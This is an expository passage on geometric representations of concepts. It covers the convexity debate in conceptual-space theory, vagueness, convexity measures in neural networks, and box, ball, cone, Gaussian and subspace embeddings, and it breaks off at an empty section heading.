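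The metric can also change what "between" means. In *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*, Bechberger and Kühnberger (2018) consider the concept "child" in a space of age and height. Under city-block distance, every point in the rectangle with opposite corners a and b lies on a shortest route from a to b, so it counts as between them. A convex region that contains a two-year-old of 85 centimetres and a fourteen-year-old of 165 centimetres must then also contain a two-year-old of 165 centimetres, so it cannot represent the fact that older children are taller. The example is imperfect, because a two-year-old of that height would still be a child, but the same difficulty arises for any concept whose members vary along two correlated dimensions. Bechberger and Kühnberger use star-shaped regions with graded edges instead.

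Even Euclidean distance does not guarantee convexity if people give different concepts different weights. Someone who has seen hundreds of dogs but only one fox may hesitate to call an unfamiliar animal a fox. Hernández-Conde suggests multiplying the distance to each prototype by 1 + 1/n, where n is the number of examples seen. The distance to the fox prototype then doubles, while the distance to the dog prototype hardly changes. If the fox prototype is at (0, 0) and the dog prototype is at (3, 0), the region for "fox" shrinks to a disc of radius 2 centred at about (−1, 0). The region for "dog" is everything outside that disc, including the points on its far side, so it has a hole in it and is not convex.

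Gärdenfors replied in *Convexity is an empirical law in the theory of conceptual spaces* (2019). He accepts most of the geometry, but says that he never proposed convexity as a necessary truth and that the theory has content because this prediction could turn out false. In his view, experiments should determine whether people's concepts use a non-Euclidean metric and, if so, whether they are non-convex. He knows of no psychological data that support weighting prototypes by the number of examples.

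He also denies that convexity depends on prototypes. Length, weight and temperature have no most typical value, yet "long" and "heavy" are convex, since any weight between two heavy weights is also heavy. A direction and a cut-off represent threshold concepts like these.

One of Hernández-Conde's two more concrete counterexamples is the apple, whose outline is not convex because it has a dent at the top. Gärdenfors answers that the thesis concerns the collection of apple shapes, not the shape of one apple. Under the thesis, a shape midway between two apple shapes should also be an apple shape. This answer is sound, though he concedes that nobody can test it directly until someone specifies the dimensions of shape.

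The other counterexample is the swan, which can be black or white but not, apparently, any colour in between. Gärdenfors replies that colour does not determine whether a bird is a swan. If explorers found a yellow bird that was like a swan in every other way, they would call it a swan, as Europeans did with the black swans of Australia. This reply is plausible for swans, but a fair test of convexity has to fix the dimensions beforehand. Otherwise a theorist could drop any dimension on which a concept has a gap, and few gaps would count against the thesis.

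The best evidence that people's concepts are convex comes from colour words, which in many languages cover very nearly convex regions. Igor Douven, a philosopher working on the theory, also found that people's use of "bowl" and "vase" for vessels of varying height and width mostly fits convex regions. We can't infer much from either finding about concepts such as "build file" or "confidential", because colour and shape have a handful of known dimensions, and nobody has identified comparable dimensions for abstract concepts.

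### Vague boundaries

Many concepts lack the sharp edges of Voronoi cells. For example, people hesitate over some shades between red and orange. Douven, Decock and colleagues (2011) point out in *Vagueness* that some of these borderline shades are clearly more red than orange. A boundary made up only of shades equally far from the two prototypes would exclude them, because every shade on it would be equally red and orange. They call this the thickness problem, since the boundary needs some width.

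Their solution replaces each prototype with an area. When Brent Berlin and Paul Kay asked people to mark the best examples of a colour on a chart, participants often marked more than one. Douven and colleagues therefore choose one point from each concept's typical area, draw the Voronoi cells for those points, and repeat this for every possible choice. They then overlay all the diagrams. A shade is clearly red if it falls in the cell for red in every diagram, and borderline if it does so in only some.

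Suppose typical reds run from 0 to 2 on a scale and typical oranges from 8 to 10. Each diagram uses one point from each range and places the boundary halfway between them, so the boundary can be anywhere from 4 to 6. Shades below 4 are clearly red, shades above 6 are clearly orange, and those in between are borderline. If all choices of points are equally likely, a shade at 4.5 is red in seven eighths of the diagrams and a shade at 5 in half of them. These shares are one natural way to define degrees of membership. Decock and Douven develop an account of such degrees within a version of the same framework in *What is Graded Membership?*.

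Vagueness is therefore compatible with convexity. The clear reds form a convex region because they are the overlap of many convex cells. The region of borderline cases usually isn't convex, because it separates two concepts along a boundary that can bend.

A machine-learning model can also give concepts graded edges from the start. In *The Conceptual VAE*, Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022) trained a network on simple pictures of coloured shapes, each with four labels such as "blue, small, circle, top". The network learned a bell curve with its own centre and width for each label. Membership falls off smoothly with distance from the centre, so "blue" has no sharp boundary.

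Douven and colleagues say that conceptual spaces work very well for perceptual concepts but do not obviously apply to more complex and abstract ones. Their method also depends on which typical areas and rival concepts someone supplies. If a person has never said what "old" means for a build file, the overlaid diagrams can show a wide band of doubtful cases, but an agent must still decide how to handle them.

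### Measuring convexity in trained networks

Researchers can directly inspect a neural network's internal states, which are lists of numbers, but not the space in which a person holds concepts. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, tested whether networks represent classes as convex regions. The final version appeared in *Nature Communications* in July 2025.

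They took five networks pretrained on unlabelled data, froze each one, and trained a linear layer on top of it to assign class labels. They also studied fine-tuned versions, in which further training on the labels had adjusted most or all of the network. A class's decision region is the set of points that the network assigns to that class, correctly or not.

| Data | Network | Classes | Accuracy when frozen (%) | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | Graph score with random labels (%) |
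|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 46.8 | 83.6 | 0.13 |
| Wrist movements | ResNet | 4 | 72.2 | 77.0 | 25.05 |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 64 | 99.9 | 9.15 |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 60 | 68.9 | 5.13 |
| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 85.3 | 93.5 | 12.74 |

One of the two measures follows the definition of convexity directly. Researchers record the network's internal states at some layer for two photographs that it labels "dog", then place ten equally spaced points on the straight line between those states. They feed each point through the remaining layers and count how many the network still labels "dog". If the count is eight, the pair scores 80%. The score for the class is the average over many pairs.

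The other measure, which Tětková and colleagues call graph convexity, links every data point to its ten nearest neighbours. For two points in the same class, it finds the shortest route along these links, and the score is the share of intermediate points that belong to the class. Two directly linked points score 100%, and two points with no route between them score zero. The measure follows links because straight lines can pass through states that no real input produces. On the loop of months, the shortest route would stay on the loop.

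The two measures can give different results. A class made up of two separate clumps can fill a convex region and still have a low graph score, because the shortest route between the clumps may run through another class or not exist. Across classes, the correlation between the measures was 0.57.

The straight-line measure has an advantage over cosine similarity because rotating, shifting or stretching a space keeps straight lines straight, and so keeps convex regions convex. The distortion of queries and keys that changes angles inside a transformer would therefore leave convexity intact. Graph convexity is less robust, since stretching the space in one direction can change which points are neighbours.

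All the graph scores were well above those for random labels, which are close to one divided by the number of classes. Fine-tuning generally increased convexity in all five domains. For blood cells, the graph score reached 78.4% in the frozen network and 98.9% after fine-tuning. In the network for wrist movements, the straight-line score was already about 80% at the first layer measured.

Random labels are a weak baseline, however, because they scatter each class over the whole space. Any labelling that puts similar inputs together will do better. A star-shaped class would beat random labels, and a class in several clumps might too. The results show that the classes are quite cohesive, and the researchers accordingly describe the convexity as approximate. But the results do not show that convex regions describe the classes better than star-shaped ones would, which was the point in dispute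 between Hernández-Conde and Gärdenfors.

### What the last layer guarantees

Some of the highest scores follow from the mathematics of the classifier. The last layer gives each class k a score wₖ · z, where z is the internal state and wₖ is a list of weights, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Class k beats class j when

(wₖ − wⱼ) · z > 0

which is again a half-space. The region for class k is the overlap of these half-spaces, so it is convex, as Tětková and colleagues prove. This holds for any weights at all, including random ones. A straight-line score of 100% at the last layer is therefore not a discovery about what the network has learned.

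Scores at earlier layers are more informative, because the layers after them can bend straight lines. A high straight-line score at an earlier layer means that the rest of the network does not bend these lines much where that would affect the classification. Some of the convexity in the layers just before the last may still come from the last layer, if those layers change the internal state only slightly. The theorem also doesn't cover graph convexity, even at the last layer. The frozen blood-cell network scored 100% on straight lines at the last layer but only 78.4% on the graph, possibly because some cell types form separate clumps.

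The theorem also applies to the labels the network assigns rather than the true labels, so a region can be convex without matching the true class. The frozen photograph network misclassified more than half of its test images, yet each of its thousand regions was perfectly convex at the last layer.

### Does convexity predict learning?

Gärdenfors's claim about learning suggests that a network should learn a class more easily if the class is already convex. Tětková and colleagues compared each class's convexity before fine-tuning with its recall afterwards, which is the share of its members that the network recognises. The correlation was 0.22 ± 0.06 for graph convexity and 0.24 ± 0.06 for straight-line convexity, so convexity accounted for about 5 or 6% of the variation in recall.

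The supplement to the 2025 journal version breaks a similar comparison down by domain. Graph convexity at the last layer explained 7% of the variation in recall among the thousand classes of photographs, 12% among newsgroup topics and 18% among types of blood cell. It explained less than 1% among spoken digits, where fine-tuning left almost no errors to predict. It explained 69% among wrist movements, but that figure comes from only four classes. It explained 27% with all domains combined, though part of this may reflect differences between domains. Tětková and colleagues warn that scores from domains with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable.

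Among the photograph classes, convexity correlated more strongly with later accuracy than did an established alternative, intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the members of a class vary. The correlation was 0.27 for convexity and at most 0.08 for three estimates of intrinsic dimension. Convexity may also help where no labels exist. The researchers used standard clustering methods to group 5,000 photographs from 100 classes in 24 ways. The convexity of the clusters had a correlation of 0.91 with a measure of how well they matched the true classes.

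In the university's announcement, *Peeking inside AI brains*, Jensen (2025) says that convexity can predict how well a pretrained model will perform after fine-tuning. The experiment mainly supports a weaker claim, that convexity can predict which classes a model will learn well. It included only five networks, all trained on different data, so it can't show that the more convex of two models will do better at the same task.

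Jensen also reports that developers might train networks to form convex regions on purpose. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) give some reason for caution in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*. They found that the convexity of vision transformers' regions correlated with how closely the networks' representations matched data on human behaviour. Training a network to match people better generally made its regions more convex, but when fine-tuning increased convexity, the match with people did not consistently improve.

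### No place for "none of these"

A classifier that picks the highest-scoring class assigns every point in the space to one of its classes, and so does a Voronoi tessellation. In the earlier example, the "car" cell (x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 3) has no limit on the left or below, so a teapot at (−50, −50) would count as a car because vans and bicycles are even further away. Tětková and colleagues' blood-cell network classifies cells into eight normal types, so it would also assign a leukaemia cell or a photograph of a truck to one of the eight.

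The network's confidence may not reveal the mistake. To turn scores into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If two classes score 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 73%. Moving the internal state ten times as far from the origin in the same direction multiplies the scores by ten, to 20 and 10, and raises that probability to 99.995%. Unless something else in the network limits the length of its internal states, the points furthest from all the training data can receive the most confident labels.

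Adding a class called "none of these" is only a partial remedy. Developers would need examples of everything else, and the theorem would also apply to the new class, so its region at the last layer would be convex. A convex region has no holes, so "none of these" could not surround the other classes. An agent that sorts files into "build files", "documents" and "none of these" by the highest score could still put an unfamiliar database among the build files. To exclude it reliably, the region for "build files" needs a limit in every direction where other files might lie, even where there is no competing class.

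## Balls, boxes, cones and other shapes for a concept

A region for "build files" can be bounded in every direction if a model learns the region directly instead of learning which of several classes scores highest. Most such models use one simple shape for every concept. A few numbers set each region's position and size, and training adjusts them until the regions agree with known facts, such as that every car is a vehicle. The choice of shape determines how to test containment and whether applying "and", "or" or "not" to regions produces another region of the same kind.

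### Word occurrences and bell curves

In 2009, language researchers usually represented a word as a single point, computed by adding up all the contexts in which it occurred. Erk (2009), in *Representing words as regions in vector space*, asked how far around that point the word's meaning extends. Erk computed a separate point for each occurrence of a verb by averaging the verb's vector with that of its direct object, so "supersede knowledge" and "supersede collection" became two points. The verb's own occurrences served as examples inside the region, with occurrences of other verbs as examples outside it. One model learned how much a deviation from the verb's central point mattered on each of 500 dimensions. Unlike a plain distance cutoff, this lets a region be wider along some dimensions than others. A second model stored all the examples and classified a new occurrence by a majority vote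 among its five nearest neighbours.

For 120 verbs with a single meaning, the first model recognised 91.3% of new occurrences (its recall), and 99.6% of the occurrences it accepted were correct (its precision). This success is partly due to the construction, because half of every occurrence's vector is the verb's own vector, which keeps the occurrences of one verb together. Erk also trained regions to cover more specific verbs, so that "follow" included "guard" and "supersede". On this task, the first model's precision was still 95.2%, but its recall fell to 43.4%. Its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), was 59.6%, compared with 63.1% for the second model.

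In 2015, Luke Vilnis and Andrew McCallum proposed representing each word by a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Its mean μ gives the word's position, and its variances σ², usually one per dimension, give the word's spread. Membership is highest at the mean and fades with distance. A sharp cutoff, such as two standard deviations from the mean, turns the Gaussian into an ellipsoid.

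As Xiong, Nayyeri and colleagues explain in *Geometric Relational Embeddings* (2023), the comparison between two words uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another. In one dimension, the divergence of A from B is

½ [ σ_A²/σ_B² + (μ_A − μ_B)²/σ_B² − 1 + ln(σ_B²/σ_A²) ]

Suppose "vehicle" has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and "car" has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The divergence of car from vehicle is 0.71, while that of vehicle from car is 3.40. The lower number indicates that car lies inside vehicle. Cosine similarity can't indicate this because it is the same in both directions.

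The divergence is a poor test of containment on its own, though, because it also grows as a concept gets narrower. A very specific concept with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 is at the centre of "vehicle", yet its divergence from "vehicle" is 2.90. A concept with standard deviation 1 gets about the same score if its mean is 6.4, which is more than two "vehicle" standard deviations from the centre.

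### Balls and cones

A ball is the region that a distance cutoff marks off. Ball A, with centre c_A and radius r_A, lies inside ball B when

|c_A − c_B| + r_A ≤ r_B

If "vehicle" is a ball centred at (0, 0) with radius 4 and "car" is a ball centred at (2, 0) with radius 1, the distance between the centres plus the radius of "car" is 3. This is less than 4, so "car" lies inside "vehicle" and every car is a vehicle. If the centre of "car" moves to (3.5, 0), the sum is 4.5 and part of "car" lies outside "vehicle". When two balls partly overlap, the shared region is lens-shaped, so a model that stores only balls can't store "military vehicle" exactly as the overlap of "military" and "vehicle".

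In 2016, Ivan Vendrov and colleagues introduced order embeddings, which use cones instead. In the simplest version, a concept has a corner a, and its region contains every point x with xᵢ ≥ aᵢ on every dimension i. If the corner of "vehicle" is (1, 1) and the corner of "car" is (3, 2), the cone for "car" lies inside the cone for "vehicle" because both coordinates of its corner are at least as large. The overlap of two such cones is another cone, whose corner takes the larger coordinate on each dimension.

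These cones have no upper limit, so any two overlap. If "bicycle" has its corner at (1, 4), every point above and to the right of (3, 4) counts as both a car and a bicycle. The model therefore can't represent mutually exclusive concepts.

Later cones have an angle, like a pie slice that extends outwards forever. In the plane, the complement of a 60-degree slice is a 300-degree slice, so "not" always gives another slice. But two wide slices can overlap in two separate pieces, so "and" reliably gives a single slice only if neither is wider than 180 degrees. Xiong and colleagues also describe a stricter negation, the polar cone, which contains the directions at least 90 degrees away from everything in the original. For a 60-degree slice, the polar cone is 120 degrees wide, and the remaining 180 degrees belong to neither the concept nor its negation.

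### Boxes

A box has a lower and an upper limit on each dimension, and a point belongs to it if every coordinate is between its two limits. A box is thus an intersection of half-spaces whose boundaries run parallel to the axes. Take three boxes in the plane:

- vehicle = [0, 4] × [0, 2], with an area of 8
- car = [0.5, 2.5] × [0, 1], with an area of 2
- military equipment = [3, 5] × [1, 3], with an area of 4

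"Car" lies inside "vehicle" because, on both dimensions, its lower limit is no lower and its upper limit no higher. On each dimension, the overlap of two boxes runs from the larger lower limit to the smaller upper limit. For "vehicle" and "military equipment", the overlap is [3, 4] × [1, 2], which has an area of 1. A tank at (3.5, 1.5) is in both boxes, while a field radio at (4.5, 2.5) is military equipment but not a vehicle. For "car" and "military equipment", the horizontal lower limit would be 3 and the upper limit 2.5, so the boxes don't overlap.

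The volumes, which are areas in this example, also give conditional probabilities:

P(A given B) = Vol(A ∩ B) / Vol(B)

The probability that a car is a vehicle is 2/2 = 1. The probability that a vehicle is a car is 2/8 = 0.25, because the "car" box fills a quarter of the "vehicle" box. The probability that a piece of military equipment is a vehicle is also 1/4 = 0.25, but the probability that a vehicle is military equipment is only 1/8.

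These probabilities apply to a point chosen uniformly at random from the box. They match the real share of cars among vehicles only if training fits the volumes to data on such shares. If training uses only the fact that every car is a vehicle, the "car" box can fill a quarter of the "vehicle" box or a thousandth of it.

"Vehicle or military equipment" has an area of 8 + 4 − 1 = 11, but isn't a box. The smallest box around both, [0, 5] × [0, 3], has an area of 15 and includes points such as (1, 2.5) that belong to neither. "Vehicle but not car" has an area of 6 and is a rectangle with a notch in its lower edge. A program can still classify a single point by checking each box separately and combining the answers, but these shapes cause more trouble when a model has to store the combined concept as one region.

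A box also can't follow a diagonal, so it can't represent the fact that older children are taller. City-block distance caused the same problem. Rotating the space by 45 degrees would turn boxes into diamonds, so whether a concept fits a box depends on the choice of axes, while whether it is convex does not.

### Subspaces

*Native Logical and Hierarchical Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2025) represents a concept as a linear subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat through the origin. A broader concept has a subspace with more dimensions. Each subspace has a projection matrix P, which maps any point to the nearest point in the subspace.

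A point x belongs to a subspace if Px = x, where P is the orthogonal projection onto that subspace. Few points lie exactly on a line or plane, so a graded test such as |Px|²/|x|² is more practical. If "car" is the horizontal axis and x = (3, 4), the result is 9/25 = 0.36. For a one-dimensional subspace, this is the square of the cosine similarity.

The score for whether A lies inside B is

Tr(P_A P_B) / Tr(P_A)

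where Tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The trace of a projection matrix equals the number of dimensions of its subspace. If "vehicle" is a plane and "car" a line within it, the score for "car" inside "vehicle" is 1, and the score for "vehicle" inside "car" is 1/2. During training, Moreira and colleagues use softened projection matrices so that the number of dimensions can change gradually, which means that in practice even perfect containment scores a little below 1.

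When concepts are subspaces, "and" is the intersection of two subspaces, "or" is the smallest subspace containing both, and "not" is the set of directions at right angles to everything in the original. Subspaces are the only shape here for which all three operations produce the same kind of shape. However, "or" includes too much and "not" includes too little. Suppose that, in the plane, "car" is the horizontal axis, "bicycle" is the vertical axis and "bus" is a diagonal line through the origin. "Car or bicycle" is then the entire plane. In ordinary logic, "bus and (car or bicycle)" means the same as "(bus and car) or (bus and bicycle)", but here the first is the whole of "bus" and the second contains only the origin.

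The following table shows which operations on two regions of one shape give the same shape again.

| Shape | Numbers stored in n dimensions | "And" | "Or" | "Not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | n + 1 | no | no | no |
| Gaussian, one variance per dimension | 2n | yes, by multiplying and rescaling | no | no |
| Box | 2n | yes | no | no |
| Cone with a corner | n | yes | no | no |
| Slice of the plane | 2 | up to 180 degrees | no | yes |
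| Subspace with k dimensions | up to kn | yes | yes, but too large | yes, but too small |

### Training boxes

Training usually works by gradient descent. A program calculates how a small change in each number would affect an error score, and then changes the numbers in the direction that reduces it. Chheda, Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *Box Embeddings*, a description of a software library, use the following error for the fact that Y lies inside X:

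−log [ Vol(X ∩ Y) / Vol(Y) ]

The loss is zero when box Y is entirely inside box X and increases as more of Y sticks out. Training is difficult when the boxes start out apart. In one dimension, let "vehicle" be [0, 4] and "forklift" be [6, 7]. The formula for the length of their overlap gives 4 − 6 = −2, which counts as zero. Moving "forklift" to [5.9, 6.9] gives −1.9, which also counts as zero. Small changes to either box leave the overlap at zero, so there is no gradient to indicate which way to move the box.

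A common repair replaces each side length s with the softplus function,

T log(1 + e^(s/T))

which is always positive. With T = 1, a length of −2 becomes 0.127 and a length of −1.9 becomes 0.139, so moving the forklift closer now reduces the error. The price is some inaccuracy, since a true overlap of 1 becomes 1.31. A smaller T makes it more accurate but nearly removes the signal. At T = 0.1, a length of −2 becomes about 0.0000000002.

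Gumbel boxes soften the limits themselves, by treating each one as a random quantity. A point's membership is the probability that it falls between the lower and upper limits on every dimension, so it is close to 1 deep inside a large box and fades towards 0 outside. Dasgupta, Boratko and colleagues (2021), in *Word2Box*, explain why the limits follow a Gumbel distribution: the larger of two such quantities also has a Gumbel distribution, so the overlap of two Gumbel boxes is a Gumbel box too. The calculation replaces the larger of two lower limits a and b with

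β log(e^(a/β) + e^(b/β))

where β sets the amount of softening. This responds to changes in both limits, whereas an ordinary maximum responds only to the larger.

Training can also go wrong after the boxes overlap. Once Y is inside X, the error is zero however loosely Y fits, so a parent box can become far too large. Chheda and colleagues tested a penalty for large boxes on WordNet, a database that arranges English words by "is a kind of" links. They trained a model on the direct links among 82,114 entries and tested whether it could recognise indirect ones. The penalty raised the F1 score from 44.2% to 59.4%. If the boxes nested perfectly along the direct links, every indirect link would follow, so the remaining errors come from boxes that don't nest properly or that contain things they shouldn't. When training also included half the indirect links, the penalty raised the score from 89.1%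 to 94.2%.

The opposite failure is a child box that shrinks to almost no volume, since a box that small fits inside nearly any parent. *Taxonomy Maintenance In The Wild Over Evolving Scholarly Data* (2026) prevents this by penalizing boxes below a minimum volume.

*TaxoBell* (Mishra, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) avoids hard edges by converting each box to a Gaussian whose mean is the box's centre and whose standard deviation on each dimension is half the box's width. In a test that added new concepts to an existing hierarchy of scientific fields, the method ranked the right parent first for 49.0% of them, against 25.3% for BoxTaxo, an earlier method with ordinary boxes. Four methods that represent concepts as points also beat BoxTaxo, with scores from 26.5% to 39.5%.

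The 49.0% came from ranking candidate parents by how much their Gaussians overlapped with the new concept's, a symmetric measure. Ranking by the directional Kullback–Leibler divergence gave 48.0%. Removing the overlap term from training cut a similar score from 50.9% to 11.8%, while removing the directional term lowered it much less. Similarity seems to account for most of the success in finding a parent, with containment adding a smaller improvement.

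### Regions, points and curved space on hierarchies

Most of the evidence for regions comes from hierarchies like WordNet, where the main alternative is hyperbolic space. The volume of this curved space grows exponentially with distance from a point. The number of branches in a tree can also grow exponentially with depth, so a few hyperbolic dimensions can hold a large hierarchy. In ordinary space, the regions for the many kinds of animal crowd together inside the region for "animal".

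Yang and Chen, in *RegD*, imitate this property with regions in ordinary space. They start from the ball containment test and add a second measure that takes size into account. For two balls it is

( |c_A − c_B|² + (r_A − r_B)² ) / (r_A r_B)

when distances enter as squares. Two balls of radius 1 with centres 2 apart have a dissimilarity of 4. If both shrink to radius 0.1 without moving, it becomes 400. Small regions can therefore count as far apart even when they sit close together inside a parent. Yang and Chen prove that a rescaled version of this measure is exactly a hyperbolic distance.

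They trained several methods on direct "is a" links and tested them on indirect ones. The table gives F1 scores in percent for five-dimensional embeddings. MCG and Hearst are two more collections of "is a" pairs. The scores for ShadowCone come from its original paper.

| Method | Shape | Mammals | WordNet nouns | MCG | Hearst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τBox | box | 33.5 | 30.5 | 43.9 | 39.7 |
| ELBE | box | 36.8 | 30.7 | 48.4 | 41.6 |
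| ShadowCone | hyperbolic cone | 69.4 | 45.2 | 36.8 | 32.8 |
| RegD | box | 71.6 | 53.8 | 50.7 | 42.8 |
| RegD | ball | 71.8 | 58.4 | 44.9 | 37.7 |

Hyperbolic cones easily beat the earlier boxes on the two WordNet hierarchies, but those boxes beat the cones on the other two collections. RegD came first on all four, though not with every shape. With ten dimensions on WordNet nouns, RegD's balls scored 59.1%, ShadowCone 52.2% and RegD's boxes 51.3%. RegD counts one region as the parent of another when the pair's combined score falls below a threshold chosen on separate data, so the parent doesn't have to fully contain the child.

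The crowding results partly from insisting on simple shapes. Yang and Chen prove that polygons in a plane can represent any hierarchy exactly. Their construction places one point per concept at the corners of a regular polygon and gives each concept the smallest convex region that contains its own point and those of everything below it. One region then lies inside another only when the hierarchy requires it. The proof covers containment but not overlap, so the regions of two unrelated concepts can cross in the middle of the polygon even if the concepts have no members in common. The regions also have different numbers of corners, which makes the construction impractical for training.

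Moreira and colleagues' subspaces improved most on other methods when training data was scarce. After training on only the direct links among WordNet nouns, they reached an F1 score of 53.4%, compared with 43.0% for order embeddings and 29.4% for points. When training also included half of the indirect links, the subspaces scored 95.4% and hyperbolic balls 94.2%. The study did not test boxes, but Chheda and colleagues' boxes scored 59.4% and 94.2% with the same shares of links. This comparison is rough because the two studies chose their test pairs differently.

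Ordinary points did well when the task was only to reproduce known links. They scored 95.1% on mean average precision, a measure of how highly true links rank, compared with 98.6% for subspaces. Each subspace used a 128 × 128 matrix, while each point used only 128 numbers.

The gap was smaller still when the models had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The largest subspaces beat the best point-based model by 86.5% to 86.1% with one encoder, and by 85.2% to 84.7% with another. The smaller subspaces did slightly worse than points with both encoders. Subspaces were much better at predicting how strongly people consider one thing a type of another, with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.39 for points and 0.59 for Gaussians.

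### Set queries on words

Learning boxes for a hierarchy requires a list of its links, but boxes for words can also be learned from plain text. Dasgupta and colleagues trained Word2Box on about 0.9 billion words from the web. Each word had one box for when it was the middle word of a short passage and another for when it was part of the context. Training increased the overlap between the middle word's box and the boxes of all the words around it, and decreased the overlap when a random word took the middle word's place.

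The resulting boxes support queries that combine words as sets. For example, the overlap of "tongue" and "body" should resemble "mouth", while the overlap of "tongue" and "language" should resemble "dialect". The box for "bank" with "river" removed overlaps strongly with "finance". Word2Box beat a comparable point-based model on 90% of such comparisons. It also did better on most tests of word similarity, especially for rare words. The models were matched in size, since 64-dimensional boxes and 128-dimensional points both use 128 numbers per word.

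### Ontologies

An ontology is a formal vocabulary for a field, with rules about how its concepts relate. Researchers write these rules in description logics, which can express more than a hierarchy. Kronström, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Neural Network based Hierarchy-Aware Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs*, give these examples:

- Proteins are molecules.
- Carbohydrates are molecules.
- Nothing is both a carbohydrate and a protein.
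- Enzymes are molecules that catalyse a reaction.

The rules about proteins and carbohydrates translate into two boxes that lie inside "molecule" and don't overlap. The rule about enzymes also requires a representation of "catalyse". A simple option is a fixed arrow r, so that something at x catalyses whatever is at x + r. Suppose "reaction" is [10, 12] × [0, 2] and the arrow is (9, 0). Everything that catalyses a reaction then lies in [1, 3] × [0, 2]. If "molecule" is [0, 2] × [0, 5], "enzyme" is the overlap of these two boxes, [1, 2] × [0, 2].

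An early method called ELEm used balls, which can't represent this overlap exactly. Its successor ELBE replaced them with boxes but still represents each relation as an arrow r, so an enzyme at x can catalyse only what is at x + r. If the enzyme catalyses two reactions whose boxes don't overlap, no arrow can represent both facts. Two later methods, Box²EL and TransBox, use boxes for relations too, so one thing can relate to many others.

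Boxes can represent some sets of rules exactly. *BoxLitE* (2026) proves this by constructing boxes that faithfully reproduce a description-logic knowledge base, but the number of dimensions in the construction grows with the number of relations multiplied by the number of individuals.

Yang and Chen tested whether their measure improved ELBE and ELEm on three biomedical ontologies. It helped on all three when the task was to infer statements that followed from the training data. For ELBE in five dimensions, the F1 score rose from 36.9% to 50.0% on the Gene Ontology and from 43.1% to 58.7% on an anatomy ontology. Results were mixed when the task was to predict statements held back from training. ELBE's score on the anatomy ontology rose from 25.1% to 41.4%, but ELEm's fell from 23.1% to 21.7%. On the Gene Ontology, ELEm's balls reached 54.5% and ELBE's boxes only 32.8%, even though boxes are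 better suited to the logic.

Practical gains can also be small. Kronström and colleagues predicted how fast yeast grows after the deletion of two genes. Their model explained 36.0% of the variation in growth without the ontology's class structure. Training the boxes to respect that structure raised this to 37.7%.

### A box for each prompt

Prompts for language models also form hierarchies. For example, any text that satisfies "write a romantic adventure story" also satisfies "write a romantic story". *PROMPT2BOX* (Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to output a box for each prompt, with the boxes of more specific prompts inside those of more general ones. One can interpret a prompt's box as the set of its valid responses.

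The box encoder starts from MPNet, an existing sentence encoder, and adds two small networks, one for the box's centre and one for its width. It was trained on about 203,000 examples. Some were real prompts that the language model GPT-4.1 rewrote in increasingly general forms. Others combined the same main goal with different constraints, to teach the encoder that two prompts can share a topic without either containing the other.

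In one test, the encoder received a prompt and had to find a stricter version of it. It succeeded 73.8% of the time with boxes, 65.9% with hyperbolic embeddings and 64.0% with ordinary points. When Bhuiya and colleagues removed the examples that taught containment, boxes still led, 68.7% to 62.7%, so both the shape and the data contributed.

Another test used the nearest prompts to predict how well 17 language models would respond to a new prompt. Without the containment examples, boxes and points did almost equally well, with average errors of 1.561 and 1.560. Adding the examples reduced the boxes' error to 1.528 but increased the points' error to 1.606. The point model could only represent a general prompt and its stricter version as similar, which probably made easy prompts harder to distinguish from difficult ones.

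### When containment is too easy

A concept's region may contain things that don't belong in it, even if it contains everything that does. *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) examines models that place images and their captions in hyperbolic space, where a caption's region should contain the images that fit it. In one model, 99.6% of matching captions and image crops passed the containment test, but so did 42.4% of random pairs. In a modified version of the model, all matching and random pairs passed.

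For an agent, the random pairs matter at least as much as the matching ones, because a region for "my old build files" that contained every old build file would be useless if it also contained 42% of the other files on the disk.

### Where the regions come from

All of these regions come from training designed to produce them. Erk's regions and Word2Box's boxes are learned from which words occur together in text, RegD's regions from lists of "is a" pairs, and the prompt encoder's from examples of stricter and looser prompts. *Taxonomy Maintenance In The Wild Over Evolving Scholarly Data* leaves the language model BERT unchanged and trains a separate network on parent–child pairs to convert BERT's embeddings into boxes. The accuracy of that network's boxes shows that BERT's embeddings contain useful information about the hierarchy, but not that BERT itself represents concepts as boxes. Ordinary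 language-model training doesn't require concepts to line up with the coordinate axes, as boxes do.

Somebody therefore has to supply suitable training data, and there may not be enough of it. Bhuiya and colleagues consider the shortage of containment examples a major reason few people use box encoders, and they warn that their own encoder may work less well in specialised fields. It can assign a box to a new prompt such as "delete my old build files", and might correctly place "delete last year's compiled files from my project folder" inside it. But it was trained on comparisons of prompts with other prompts and with written responses, not with files on a disk, so it would need different examples to learn which files the prompt covers.

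## Half-spaces and polytopes in language models

Unlike box encoders, ordinary language models are not trained to form regions, so any regions in their activation spaces must arise in some other way. Half-spaces are the simplest candidates, because a direction already in the model and a threshold are enough to define one.

A single half-space usually covers more than the intended concept. Suppose three directions track whether a compiler produced a file, how old the file is, and whether it belongs to the user. A threshold on the compiler direction alone includes every compiled file, even new ones and those that belong to other people. The concept "my old build files" is the intersection of three half-spaces, one for each direction.

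Adding a condition can only shrink a region, so if one concept includes all of another's conditions, its region lies inside the other's. For example, if "bird" requires feathers and egg-laying, and "eagle" requires both plus hunting, the region for "eagle" lies inside the region for "bird".

The overlap may still extend without limit in many directions. Bounding a region takes at least three half-spaces in a plane, four in ordinary space and 769 in 768 dimensions, and only a bounded overlap is a polytope. With three conditions in 768 dimensions, a point can move in 765 independent directions without changing its result on any of them, so an input quite unlike any file could still meet all three conditions.

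### Concept activation vectors and regions

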